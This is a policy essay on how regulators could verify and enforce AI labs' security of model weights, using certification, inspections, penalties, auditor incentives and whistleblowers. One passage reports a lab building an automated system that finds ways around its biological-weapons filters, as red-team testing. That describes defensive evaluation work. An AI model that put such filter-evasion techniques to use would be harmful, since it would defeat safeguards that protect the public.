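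This kind of selection makes it hard to tell whether certification improves security, but it also makes a certificate a useful signal, because the careful firms are the ones that get certified. If the law required every firm to get certified, this sorting would disappear unless the test was hard for careless firms to pass.

Such and colleagues avoided the selection problem in *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) by checking the scheme's controls against known vulnerabilities in small firms' networks. The controls worked well against remote attacks that used widely available tools. This is good evidence about the controls, but little evidence of how they would perform against a state that targets an AI lab with new tools.

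Under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, an auditor certifies that an organisation has a sound process for identifying and treating its risks. The organisation decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and chooses many of the controls after its own risk assessment, so two certified companies can have very different security. Comparisons between certified and uncertified companies are also subject to selection bias, because companies choose whether to seek certification.

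A scheme with several grades can leave firms stuck at the lowest. In Japan's planned rating system, firms earn three stars by declaring their own compliance, with confirmation from a security expert, and four by getting certified by an outside body. In Kanai and Matsuura's main simulation, three stars cost a firm 60,000 units of money and four cost 75,000. Firms sought three stars once about 11 per cent of the market used the system, because they would otherwise have lost customers, and four once about 66 per cent used it, because the extra star brought in new business. When Kanai and Matsuura lowered the cost of three stars to 50,000, firms entered sooner but never moved up to four, even when the whole market used the system.

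The simulation models a subsidy as a cut in security spending, so the subsidy also lowers the firm's protection. A real subsidy could reduce what the firm pays without changing its protection. With the same numbers, the firm would still stop at three stars, because moving up would cost it 25,000 and bring in at most 20,000 in new business and about 1,700 in avoided losses. The better remedy is to reserve more business for firms with higher ratings. If four stars brought in 50 per cent more new business, the subsidised firms would move up once about 78 per cent of the market used the system. All these numbers come from chosen parameters, not from data on Japanese firms.

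Kanai and Matsuura expect mandatory schemes to have the same weakness, because a penalty pushes firms to the minimum grade but gives them no reason to exceed it. If a government bought from any AI lab certified at SL3, every lab might reach SL3 and stop there.

Published ratings also inform attackers. The simulation assumes that ratings only deter attacks. Three stars cut the chance of an attack by 10 per cent, and five stars cut it by half. That may be right for criminals choosing among thousands of firms, but a state choosing among a few AI labs could use the ratings to find the weakest one. A regulator might therefore do better to keep exact grades confidential.

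### What the leading labs claim

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the company's protections for unreleased model weights, which include encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. OpenAI also cites ISO 27001 certification, adversarial testing, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside accountant checks whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months.

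OpenAI's certificates mean that outsiders have checked part of its security. But many ordinary businesses hold the same certificates, which were not designed to show whether a company could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The framework also doesn't name the kind of attacker that OpenAI's defences should stop, so it is hard to say what would count as falling short.

Google DeepMind's claims are somewhat easier to test. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commentary welcomed the change but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability. Recommending a level also does not show that a lab has reached it. In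 an earlier version, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply and said that some of its own practices might exceed them.

Anthropic has published the most about its plans, including a record of how they have changed. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The security standard that followed, ASL-3, was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

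In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting unguarded access to a model. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get this access by tricking the model than by stealing its weights, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk.

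That reasoning may be correct, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A lab with poor security could also meet a standard by rewriting it shortly before the deadline, so meeting a self-written standard is a weak signal of good security.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations include security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to this on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

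Anthropic promises less in the new policy, but outsiders may learn more from it. A lab may promise to reach SL4 whatever its rivals do, but outsiders learn little from that promise if they expect the lab to abandon it under pressure. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this condition had been met, since it depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals.

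### How much of this outsiders have checked

Anthropic reports every few months on the risks its models pose. The February 2026 report has more than 100 pages, and its contents page shows that about two of them cover the security of model weights. Another appendix is entirely redacted.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. A trust that oversees Anthropic can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this does not cover how well its safeguards work.

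Outside reviewers can be critical when they get access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the part of the February report about automated research (METR 2026). It used some non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This is encouraging evidence that METR is independent, but the review did not cover weight security.

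Anthropic tried a quicker check on the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes and opened by acknowledging the model's conflict of interest. A check like this could catch careless omissions, but it can't reassure someone who doubts Anthropic, because Anthropic trained the model and decided what it could read.

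Anthropic also grades its own progress on security goals. It publishes a list of them, from which it says it removed some details to avoid informing attackers (Anthropic, 2026). One goal was to build a small prototype of its research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical protection. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on other security improvements. In October, it said it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal, though it had not focused on physical controls.

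Outsiders can see this partial success because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates. That makes it harder for the company to lower its targets quietly. But outsiders can't tell from the document whether the prototype works or how much safer the real weights have become.

A dispute in November 2025 shows how hard it is to check even a fairly specific claim. Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate spies while running its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that senior executives at those companies could give their own staff physical access to the machines, and a competent team could then extract the weights.

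Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the standard applied in every data centre without exceptions, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. He later said that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Habryka had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and he estimated that the company's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Another Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that people could reach the machines without being authorised to see the weights.

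Anthropic's reading was at least possible, and Habryka's scenario of a large American company robbing its business partner may be far-fetched. But a well-informed critic and the company disagreed about what the promise covered, and the facts that might have shown whether Anthropic was keeping it were confidential. Customers with less time and knowledge have little chance of judging such a claim.

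### Whether a lab could prove a high level of security

RAND did not write its security benchmarks as a compliance regime, so a lab could not prove it had reached SL4 simply by applying for a certificate. It could instead let outside experts examine its defences in confidence and publish only their conclusion, which would give customers useful evidence without giving attackers the details. By October 2026, Anthropic had said it would embed independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. Their findings would be more credible if someone other than the lab chose and paid them.

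The experts could also try to steal the weights. Suppose a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to have strong or weak security, and that the testers would get into a strong lab 10 per cent of the time and a weak one 80 per cent of the time. After one failed attempt, the regulator should be 82 per cent confident that the lab is strong, and after a second, independent failure, 95 per cent confident. But if the testers would get into a weak lab only 20 per cent of the time, the regulator should be just 56 per cent confident after two failures. A convincing test of SL4 therefore needs testers about as good as a leading state's hackers, and few such people work outside governments.

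Automation could make frequent testing cheaper. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took a day or two instead of weeks or months. But getting past a filter is a different task from stealing weights, and Anthropic both ran and judged the comparison.

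Other technical proofs cover only part of the problem. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had secretly replaced or altered the model, but it could not rule out that someone had copied the weights or that a forgotten copy remained on a less secure machine.

Finally, a lab could back its claims with a warranty, a public promise to pay if someone steals its weights. A promise of $10 billion for each proven theft would cost the example lab an average of $40 million a year if it spent $180 million on security, but $126 million if it spent $43 million. Because the promise costs a careful lab less, it could serve as a signal of care. Ahnert and colleagues found that letting rich firms choose their own public level of liability had much the same effect as imposing it by law.

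A promise to pay $10 billion, like a fine of that size, would give the lab a reason to spend only $90 million on security, so it would not prove that the lab was spending $180 million. A lab that promised the full $45 billion would have to show that it could pay.

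## Setting a standard for effort and deciding how often to inspect

A regulator can set an effort standard, which is a rule about what a lab must do or spend on security whether or not anyone steals its weights. It can then send inspectors to check compliance rather than wait for the lab to volunteer evidence of its care. In Ahnert and colleagues' model, a minimum standard works perfectly because every firm obeys it. A real lab will obey only if inspections and penalties make disobeying worse for it than complying, and inspectors can measure its effort only imperfectly.

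### Choosing what to measure

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when an imperfect measure is worth using. The principal already sees an outcome x, such as whether a theft has come to light, and could also look at a measure y. The agent's hidden effort is a, and f(x, y; a) is the probability of seeing x and y together at that effort. The measure y is worthless if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

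Effort appears only in h, which does not involve y, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Whenever the equation fails, the principal can use y to write a contract that leaves both sides better off, however noisy y is, provided y costs nothing to collect.

Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks. The machine can also break because of a part he doesn't control. If his employer can find out which part failed and pays him accordingly, he has the same reason to be careful and bears less risk. Similarly, investigators should record how a thief reached a lab's weights, because a theft through a software flaw that nobody knew about is weaker evidence of carelessness than a theft from a researcher's laptop.

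The table lists some measures a regulator could use.

| Measure | What a careful lab would show | How a careless lab could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Security budget | Higher spending | Relabel ordinary computing costs as security |
| Staffing | More people watching for intruders | Hire them and ignore their warnings |
| Controls in place | Few copies of the weights, few people with access | Install the controls and grant many exceptions |
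| Penetration tests (hired attackers) | Testers fail, or take longer | Restrict what the testers may attack |
| Time to fix known flaws | Days instead of months | Record flaws late or classify them as minor |

Some of these measures overlap. A regulator who has seen every line of the security budget learns nothing more from the total. The time a lab takes to fix flaws is still useful, because it shows whether the money changed how the lab works, and the records cover the whole year instead of the day of a visit.

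Several weak measures can together be strong evidence. If a careful lab does well on a measure 60 per cent of the time and a careless lab 40 per cent, one good result raises a regulator's confidence that the lab is careful from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. Five good results raise it to 88 per cent if the measures are independent, but they may not be, since one compliance team could prepare the evidence for all five.

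A regulator still has to compare a measure's value with the cost of collecting it, because Holmstrom's result does not show how much the measure is worth. The result also assumes that the principal can adjust the agent's reward or penalty. *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) shows that an informative measure can be worthless when the agent has nothing left to lose. If a breach fine already takes everything a lab owns, evidence that the lab was also careless cannot increase its punishment. This is a reason to penalise poor security before a theft, while the lab still has money.

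Outcomes alone are sometimes enough to infer effort. Chen, Zhu and Başar (2019), in *Dynamic Contract Design for Systemic Cyber Risk Management of Interdependent Enterprise Networks*, modelled a company that pays a security manager whose effort it cannot see. The company can see the level of risk in its network, which changes continuously with the manager's work and with chance. In one mathematically simple version of the model, the company can infer the effort from the risk, so it does as well as it would if it could see the effort directly. A regulator of AI labs has no comparable measure of risk.

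### The inspection condition

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, if one occurs, to detect it as soon as possible.

For the example lab, the standard is $180 million a year of well-spent security. The lab gains $93.5 million a year if it spends $43 million instead. Inspectors visit n times a year on average, and the lab pays a penalty P each time it fails. Nobody has measured how often AI labs would fail such inspections, so the example uses assumed failure rates of 80 per cent for a careless lab, which spends $43 million, and 5 per cent for a careful lab, which spends $180 million.

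The careless lab expects to pay n × 0.8 × P a year in penalties, and the careful lab n × 0.05 × P. The lab will meet the standard if the difference between these amounts exceeds what it gains by underspending. In general:

inspection frequency × (careless lab's chance of failing − careful lab's chance of failing) × penalty > gain from underspending

With one inspection a year, 0.75 times the penalty has to exceed $93.5 million, so the penalty has to be at least about $125 million. If the penalty is $1 billion, one inspection every eight years is enough.

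The careful lab's chance of failing matters for deterrence because a lab that expects to be penalised whatever it does has less reason to spend money on complying. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note that in standard economic theory, convicting the innocent weakens deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. If inspectors became so strict that a careful lab failed 30 per cent of the time, while a careless lab still failed 80 per cent, the required penalty would rise to $187 million, the same as if the careful lab failed 5 per cent of the time and the careless lab only 55 per cent. The two kinds of error differ in who pays for them, since in the strict regime a lab that met the standard would still pay an average of $56 million a year in penalties.

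The condition compares only two budgets, but a lab could also spend $150 million and hope that inspectors overlook the shortfall. Suppose the chance of failing the inspection falls steadily from 80 per cent at $43 million to 5 per cent at $180 million. Near the standard, each million dollars the lab cuts saves it $0.9 million, after counting its own higher risk of theft, and raises its chance of failing by about 0.55 percentage points. The yearly penalty must therefore be about $164 million for the full $180 million to be the lab's best choice. If the inspection caught only gross neglect, so that a lab spending $120 million passed as easily as one spending $180 million, no penalty would make the lab spend more than $120 million.

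All these figures assume that inspectors report what they find, which is doubtful when labs choose and pay them.

### Why the penalty is so much smaller than the breach fine

The $125 million penalty is about 1/360 of the $45 billion breach fine that would lead the lab to spend the same amount on security. Most of the difference arises because a careless lab is 75 percentage points more likely than a careful one to fail a yearly inspection, but only 0.86 percentage points more likely to have a theft that the regulator can prove. A dollar of penalty for failing an inspection is therefore about 87 times as effective as a dollar of breach fine.

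The remaining factor of about four comes from the standard itself. If the lab had to choose between spending $43 million and $180 million, a breach fine of $10.8 billion would make the higher budget worthwhile. But under a fine the lab can choose any budget in between, so the fine has to be large enough to justify the last and least productive million. Under a standard with a clear pass mark, the penalty only has to make passing cheaper than failing. Some of this advantage is lost when an inspection has no sharp pass mark, and the $164 million penalty for that case shows how much.

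A standard allows a smaller penalty than a breach fine, but the regulator must know the breach function to set the standard correctly, which a fine does not require. Under the alternative curve considered earlier, the public optimum was only $92 million. A regulator that wrongly required $180 million would waste about $68 million a year, though society would still be about $66 million a year better off than if the lab chose its own budget. The regulator must also be able to tell whether security money is well spent.

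### Frequent small penalties or rare large ones

A regulator can inspect less often if it sets a larger penalty, as the table shows. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each inspection costs $5 million, including the lab's time, and that inspections happen at random.

| Average frequency | Required penalty | Yearly cost of inspections | Chance that a careless lab fails at least once in five years |
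|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months | $31 million | $20 million | Almost 100% |
| Every year | $125 million | $5 million | Over 99% |
| Every two years | $249 million | $2.5 million | 92% |
| Every eight years | $1 billion | $0.6 million | 41% |
| Every 20 years | $2.5 billion | $0.25 million | 18% |

The rarest inspections save the most inspector time, but the extra risk that large, rare penalties impose can outweigh the savings on enforcement, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008). For AI labs, moving from yearly inspections to one every eight years saves only about $4 million a year, compared with a benefit of $296 million from closing the spending gap.

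Yearly inspections also work better on managers who don't expect to stay long. An executive who runs a careless lab for five years is almost certain to fail a yearly inspection. If inspections come every eight years on average, the chance of failing one is 41 per cent. The chance of facing the breach fine is 6 per cent. A government is also more likely to collect $125 million from an important company than $1 billion.

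A regulator that deters labs successfully may be tempted to stop inspecting, because visits look like a waste of money if every lab complies. But once it stops, labs have no reason to comply. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), discusses one solution, in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and commits to it. A law could commit the regulator by fixing the number of visits and setting aside money for them.

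How much the commitment matters depends on which costs and benefits the regulator counts. If a visit costs $5 million and has an 80 per cent chance of catching a careless lab, which then complies for a year, the expected public benefit exceeds the cost whenever the chance that the lab is careless is above about 2 per cent. A regulator that counted all of that benefit would keep visiting labs that almost always comply, but one that cared mostly about its own budget might stop.

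### Inspecting after something goes wrong

A regulator could also save money by inspecting only when it has a reason to. Holmstrom points out that a measure remains informative if the principal collects it only after a bad outcome. Insurers do something similar. For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine British cyber insurance underwriters. Eight relied on forms that applicants filled in, three used outside audits, and one used on-site audits. Discounts for good security could reach 25 per cent of the premium, so applicants had a reason to exaggerate.

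Panda and colleagues modelled an insurer that grants the discount without checking, then decides whether to audit a customer who files a claim after a breach. If the audit shows that the customer lied about its security, the insurer refuses to pay. This spares the insurer the cost of auditing customers who never make a claim. It works because customers must report a breach to get paid.

A lab whose weights are stolen files no claim and may not know about the theft. If inspectors visited the example lab only after a proven theft, the penalty for failing an inspection would have to be about $9.4 billion, because such thefts are rare. Minor incidents would be a much better trigger for inspections. At the rates assumed earlier, the regulator learns of about three incidents a year at the careless lab and one at the careful lab. If every known incident led to an independent inspection, a penalty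 of $38 million would be enough. The careful lab would have about one visit a year, as under a yearly schedule, but the careless lab would have about three. Tying inspections to known incidents would give the lab a strong reason to hide them, so some visits should also be random.

### Visits that the lab expects

If a lab knew that inspectors came exactly every eight years, it could raise its spending to $180 million in the year of the visit and underspend in the other seven, gaining about $650 million over the period. One inspection in eight years is therefore enough only if the lab faces the same one-in-eight chance every year.

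Even a few weeks' notice can weaken an inspection. Suppose a careless lab uses the time to delete stray copies of the weights, withdraw unnecessary access and coach its staff, which lowers its chance of failing from 80 to 30 per cent. The required yearly penalty then triples to $374 million. If the lab could lower its chance of failing to 5 per cent, no penalty would work.

Surprise visits are difficult at an AI lab because inspectors need someone to let them in and show them the systems, and a lab that routinely admits strangers at short notice is less secure. The regulator could keep a small group of vetted inspectors whom the lab already knows. It could also examine records that a lab cannot tidy up in a few weeks, such as tamper-proof logs of who copied the weights last year and records of how long each past flaw stayed open. If inspectors check 50 days picked at random from two years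 of logs, the date of the visit matters much less.

### Effort that moves to whatever inspectors check

Labs can also respond to inspections by moving effort away from work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce this problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and teach the basic skills on the test. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

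In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent divides limited attention among several tasks, and the principal measures some of them better than others. A stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. Sometimes the principal should pay a fixed wage even when a good measure of one task is available.

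Inspectors can easily count a lab's unpatched machines and overdue training courses, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the people reading the access logs are curious about odd entries. Suppose inspectors can check only half of the $180 million that the example lab should spend. The lab could spend $90 million on what they check, drop everything else, and pass. If the measured half works as well as any other $90 million of security, the chance of theft is 3.6 per cent, and society still gets three-quarters of the benefit of full compliance. That estimate is optimistic, because neglecting the other half might leave a whole route to the weights undefended.

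A fixed wage suits an agent who will do reasonable work without a bonus. A lab's equivalent motive is its own fear of theft, which in the example produces only $43 million of security. Weakening the penalties to protect unmeasured work would therefore give up a lot. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies that seem more useful. One is to forbid activities that compete with the unmeasured task, rather than reward the task itself. An inspector can't measure how carefully researchers handle copies of the weights, but he can check whether they follow a rule that bans copies outside a few machines. The other is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A lab could have one team responsible for patching, with strict deadlines, and another that only hunts for intruders. The patching team then couldn't use the hunters' budget to meet its deadlines, though the lab's managers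 would still decide how good the hunters were.

### Mandatory standards that lower security

A standard can make a lab less secure even if the lab fully complies with it. In *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016) modelled a firm with two security controls, only one of which the standard covers. The effect of a stricter standard depends on how the two controls are combined.

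The paper calls a configuration serial when an attacker has to get through both controls in turn. For example, a software filter, which the standard covers, stops some attackers, and alert staff stop some of the rest. As the filter improves, fewer attackers reach the staff, so the lab gains less from keeping the staff alert and spends less on it. In the illustration below, the staff would stop 90 per cent of attackers if there were no filter, and the lab lets this share fall in proportion to the number who get past the filter. That is the cheapest response for a lab if the cost of alertness rises with the square of the share stopped.

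| Attackers the filter stops | Share of the rest that staff stop | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% | 28% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% |

A standard that raised the filter's success rate from 10 to 50 per cent would make theft more likely, but one that raised it to 90 per cent would make theft less likely. In the proofs in the paper's *Electronic Companion*, too, security first falls and then recovers as the standard rises, provided the firm has enough at stake.

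In a parallel configuration, the controls guard separate routes, and the attacker needs to break only one. A stricter standard for one route usually makes the firm guard the other more carefully, because securing one route does little good while the other is open. In the proofs, security falls only if the standard is very strict and complying with it excuses the firm from much of its liability.

Lee (2017), in *Security Standardization for Social Welfare in the Presence of Unverifiable Control*, concludes that a regulator that cannot check one control should set a lower standard for the other when the two are layers on the same route, and a higher one when they guard different routes. As empirical evidence of the problem, Lee cites a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that organisations that adopted encryption software had more publicised data losses, apparently because they grew careless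 about other precautions.

Protecting model weights involves both configurations, because a lab has many separate routes to guard and needs several layers of defence. A regulator can be strict about closing routes with little risk that this will backfire, but it would do better to test the layers together. Testers who try to reach a decoy copy of the weights will notice if the staff behind an excellent filter have stopped paying attention.

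Hui, Hui and Yue found another side effect of mandatory security requirements when firms outsource their protection (*Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, 2012). The requirement makes the security contractor work harder, but the contractor also takes on more clients, whose systems then depend on one another. If all the leading labs met a standard by hiring the same contractor, each might be harder to rob, but a single break-in at the contractor could expose them all.

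### Standards that go out of date

Inspectors who apply the same test every year gradually lose the ability to tell careful labs from careless ones. Careless labs learn what the test covers, while careful labs may fail because they have replaced the listed controls with newer ones. If the careless lab's chance of failing fell from 80 to 50 per cent and the careful lab's rose from 5 to 15 per cent, the required yearly penalty would more than double, to $267 million. The labs themselves might not notice that the test had become less effective, since organisations often confuse high audit scores with strong security, according to *Compliance Cautions* by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues.

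Constant revision has a drawback too, because it can delay investment in security. Kianpour and Raza (2024), in *More than malware*, modelled firms facing uncertain cybersecurity rules and found that uncertainty often leads them to wait before investing. They cite an IBM survey in which 56 per cent of chief executives were delaying at least one major investment because standards in areas such as data and privacy were inconsistent. A lab that expects the rules to change next year might reasonably postpone building an isolated network.

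The regulator can reduce this conflict by keeping the obligation stable and changing the tests. The law could state which attackers a lab must be able to stop, as RAND's levels do, and let inspectors decide each year how to check that it can. A lab could then invest in lasting equipment without knowing next year's test, and would find it harder to prepare only for the test.

### Using a standard and liability together

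*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why a regulator with a good standard might still want fines for breaches. In the model, each company knows how much harm an accident of its own would cause, but the regulator knows only the distribution across companies and has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts automatically to each company's risk, but it is too weak when companies escape detection or cannot pay.

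Two hypothetical labs, a start-up and a large company, each have the example lab's breach function and $1 billion private loss. A theft would cost other people $3 billion if it were from the start-up and $15 billion if it were from the large company. The start-up could not pay any fine, while the large company could pay the ideal fine of $75 billion.

| Policy | Start-up's spending | Large company's spending | Total yearly cost to society |
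|---|---|---|---|
| Breach fine only | $43 million | $233 million | $782 million |
| Standard of $180 million only | $180 million | $180 million | $760 million |
| Standard of $106 million and breach fine | $106 million | $233 million | $719 million |

A regulator that uses both a standard and a fine can set the standard lower than it would without the fine, because the fine gives the more dangerous lab a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator does not need to know which lab is more dangerous. In this example, the combination achieves the best possible result, but only because the large company can pay the whole fine and the detection probability is 0.2.

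Shavell proves that when liability is weak enough, the best standard is the one the regulator would have chosen without it. Liability for theft by capable states is roughly that weak. If regulators detected only one theft in 50, the large company would spend just $80 million when facing a $75 billion fine, so the standard would have to go back up to $180 million for both labs.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell says that whether liability or regulation is better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each policy costs to run. For AI labs, ability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour a standard. Administrative costs favour liability, which costs little until something goes wrong, but these costs are small compared with the harm. Knowledge of the risk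 gives some support to each policy, because a lab knows its own systems best, while a government with intelligence agencies may know much more about who is trying to break in. In an extension of Shavell's earlier model that covers this case, a standard can correct for companies that underestimate the danger.

Some laws instead reduce a company's liability if it complies with a standard. Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) describe an Ohio law that limits a company's liability after a data breach if it followed a recognised security framework. This encourages companies to adopt the framework but removes their reason to go further. If the example lab could pay at most $20 billion, it would spend $121 million a year on security when faced with the breach fine. If it could escape the fine by meeting a $60 million standard, it would spend exactly $60 million, and its yearly chance of theft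 would rise from 2.8 to 5 per cent. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan also found that such relief weakens the link between a standard and actual security. A regulator that wants the benefits Shavell describes should therefore keep a lab liable even when it has met the standard.

### What whistleblowers add

Employees see much of what inspectors miss, such as whether the second person really checks an access request, whether managers grant exceptions to anyone who asks, and what the office looked like before an inspection. They can therefore report on the unmeasured work that labs are most likely to neglect. The third-hand story of the security official who dismissed the threat of Chinese theft became public only because an AI worker repeated it to outsiders.

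Whistleblowers make inspections more frequent at the labs that need them. Suppose 500 people at a careless lab know about its poor security, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The regulator then has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a tip. If a careful lab has a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken or malicious tip, and every tip leads to an inspection, a penalty of $294 million is enough to meet the inspection condition without any routine visits. Adding a random visit every eight years, on average, lowers the required penalty to about $227 million. With random visits alone, it would be $1 billion.

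These results depend on how willing employees are to speak, which is hard to predict. Employees who report their employer risk losing a well-paid job and struggling to find another in a small industry. The regulator can protect them from dismissal and keep their names secret, or pay them part of the penalty. Ten per cent of a $125 million penalty would be $12.5 million, a large sum even for a well-paid engineer. Rewards this large would also attract exaggerated claims, so the regulator should treat a tip as a reason to inspect and never as proof of a violation.

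Tight security reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. A lab that divides its work into compartments may have only 50 people who know how well it protects the weights. If each is just as willing to report, the yearly chance of a tip about a careless lab falls to about 5 per cent. With a random visit every eight years on average, the required penalty then rises to about $700 million. Employees who come forward may have to describe weaknesses that a thief could use, so they need a way to reach vetted inspectors directly. Otherwise, they might go to a journalist, and the thief could read about a weakness before the lab had fixed it.

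## Getting honest reports from the auditors

The inspection condition assumes that inspectors look carefully and report what they find. If the example lab hires a private firm to inspect it, the regulator doesn't see how hard the auditor searched, or what the auditor left out of the report to keep the lab as a client. The auditor's conduct is therefore a second hidden action, in addition to the lab's own security effort.

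Dishonest reports would quickly undo the advantages of an effort standard. With one honest inspection a year, a $125 million penalty is enough to make the lab spend $180 million on security. If auditors reported only half the failures they found, the penalty would have to be $249 million, and if they reported none, no penalty would work.

### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose the example lab pays its auditor $3 million a year, and the auditor has found serious gaps. It expects the lab to switch to a more lenient firm if it reports them, which would cost it five years of fees, or $15 million. If it writes a clean report instead, there is a 10 per cent chance that the regulator sends a second team to repeat the audit, and a repeat exposes 80 per cent of false reports. The auditor does better by telling the truth only if

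chance of a re-check × chance that a re-check exposes a false report × cost of exposure > fees lost by reporting honestly

The chance of exposure is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent, so exposure has to cost the auditor about $188 million.

Few specialist auditors are large enough to pay a $188 million fine, so most would be judgment-proof against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading labs, put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 people. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, had about 15 to 20.

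The threat of losing every other client could deter an auditor in place of the fine. If being caught in a false report would put the auditor out of business, it has reason to stay honest as long as each client provides less than 8 per cent of its income. To stay below that share, it would need at least 13 clients of equal size, and there are fewer than 13 leading labs. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions typically worry about an auditor's independence once a single client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees, and that AI auditors may find even those limits hard to meet.

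An auditor is much more tempted to report dishonestly if it also sells the lab other services. If it had a consulting contract with the lab worth $10 million a year, it would risk $65 million by reporting honestly, and exposure would have to cost it more than $800 million to deter a dishonest report. This is a good reason to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, as Brundage and colleagues advise.

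An auditor with no fear of losing the client may still be lazy. If a thorough audit costs the firm $2 million and a cursory one $500,000, skipping the work saves $1.5 million. With the same re-checks, exposure would have to cost the firm about $19 million to make thoroughness worthwhile. Removing the fear of losing the client eliminates about nine-tenths of the problem in this example.

### The experiment in Gujarat

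The best evidence on changing auditors' incentives comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

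The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

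Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems. Its first two rows cover particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
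| Dust readings that re-checks put in the same range | 19% | 14% |
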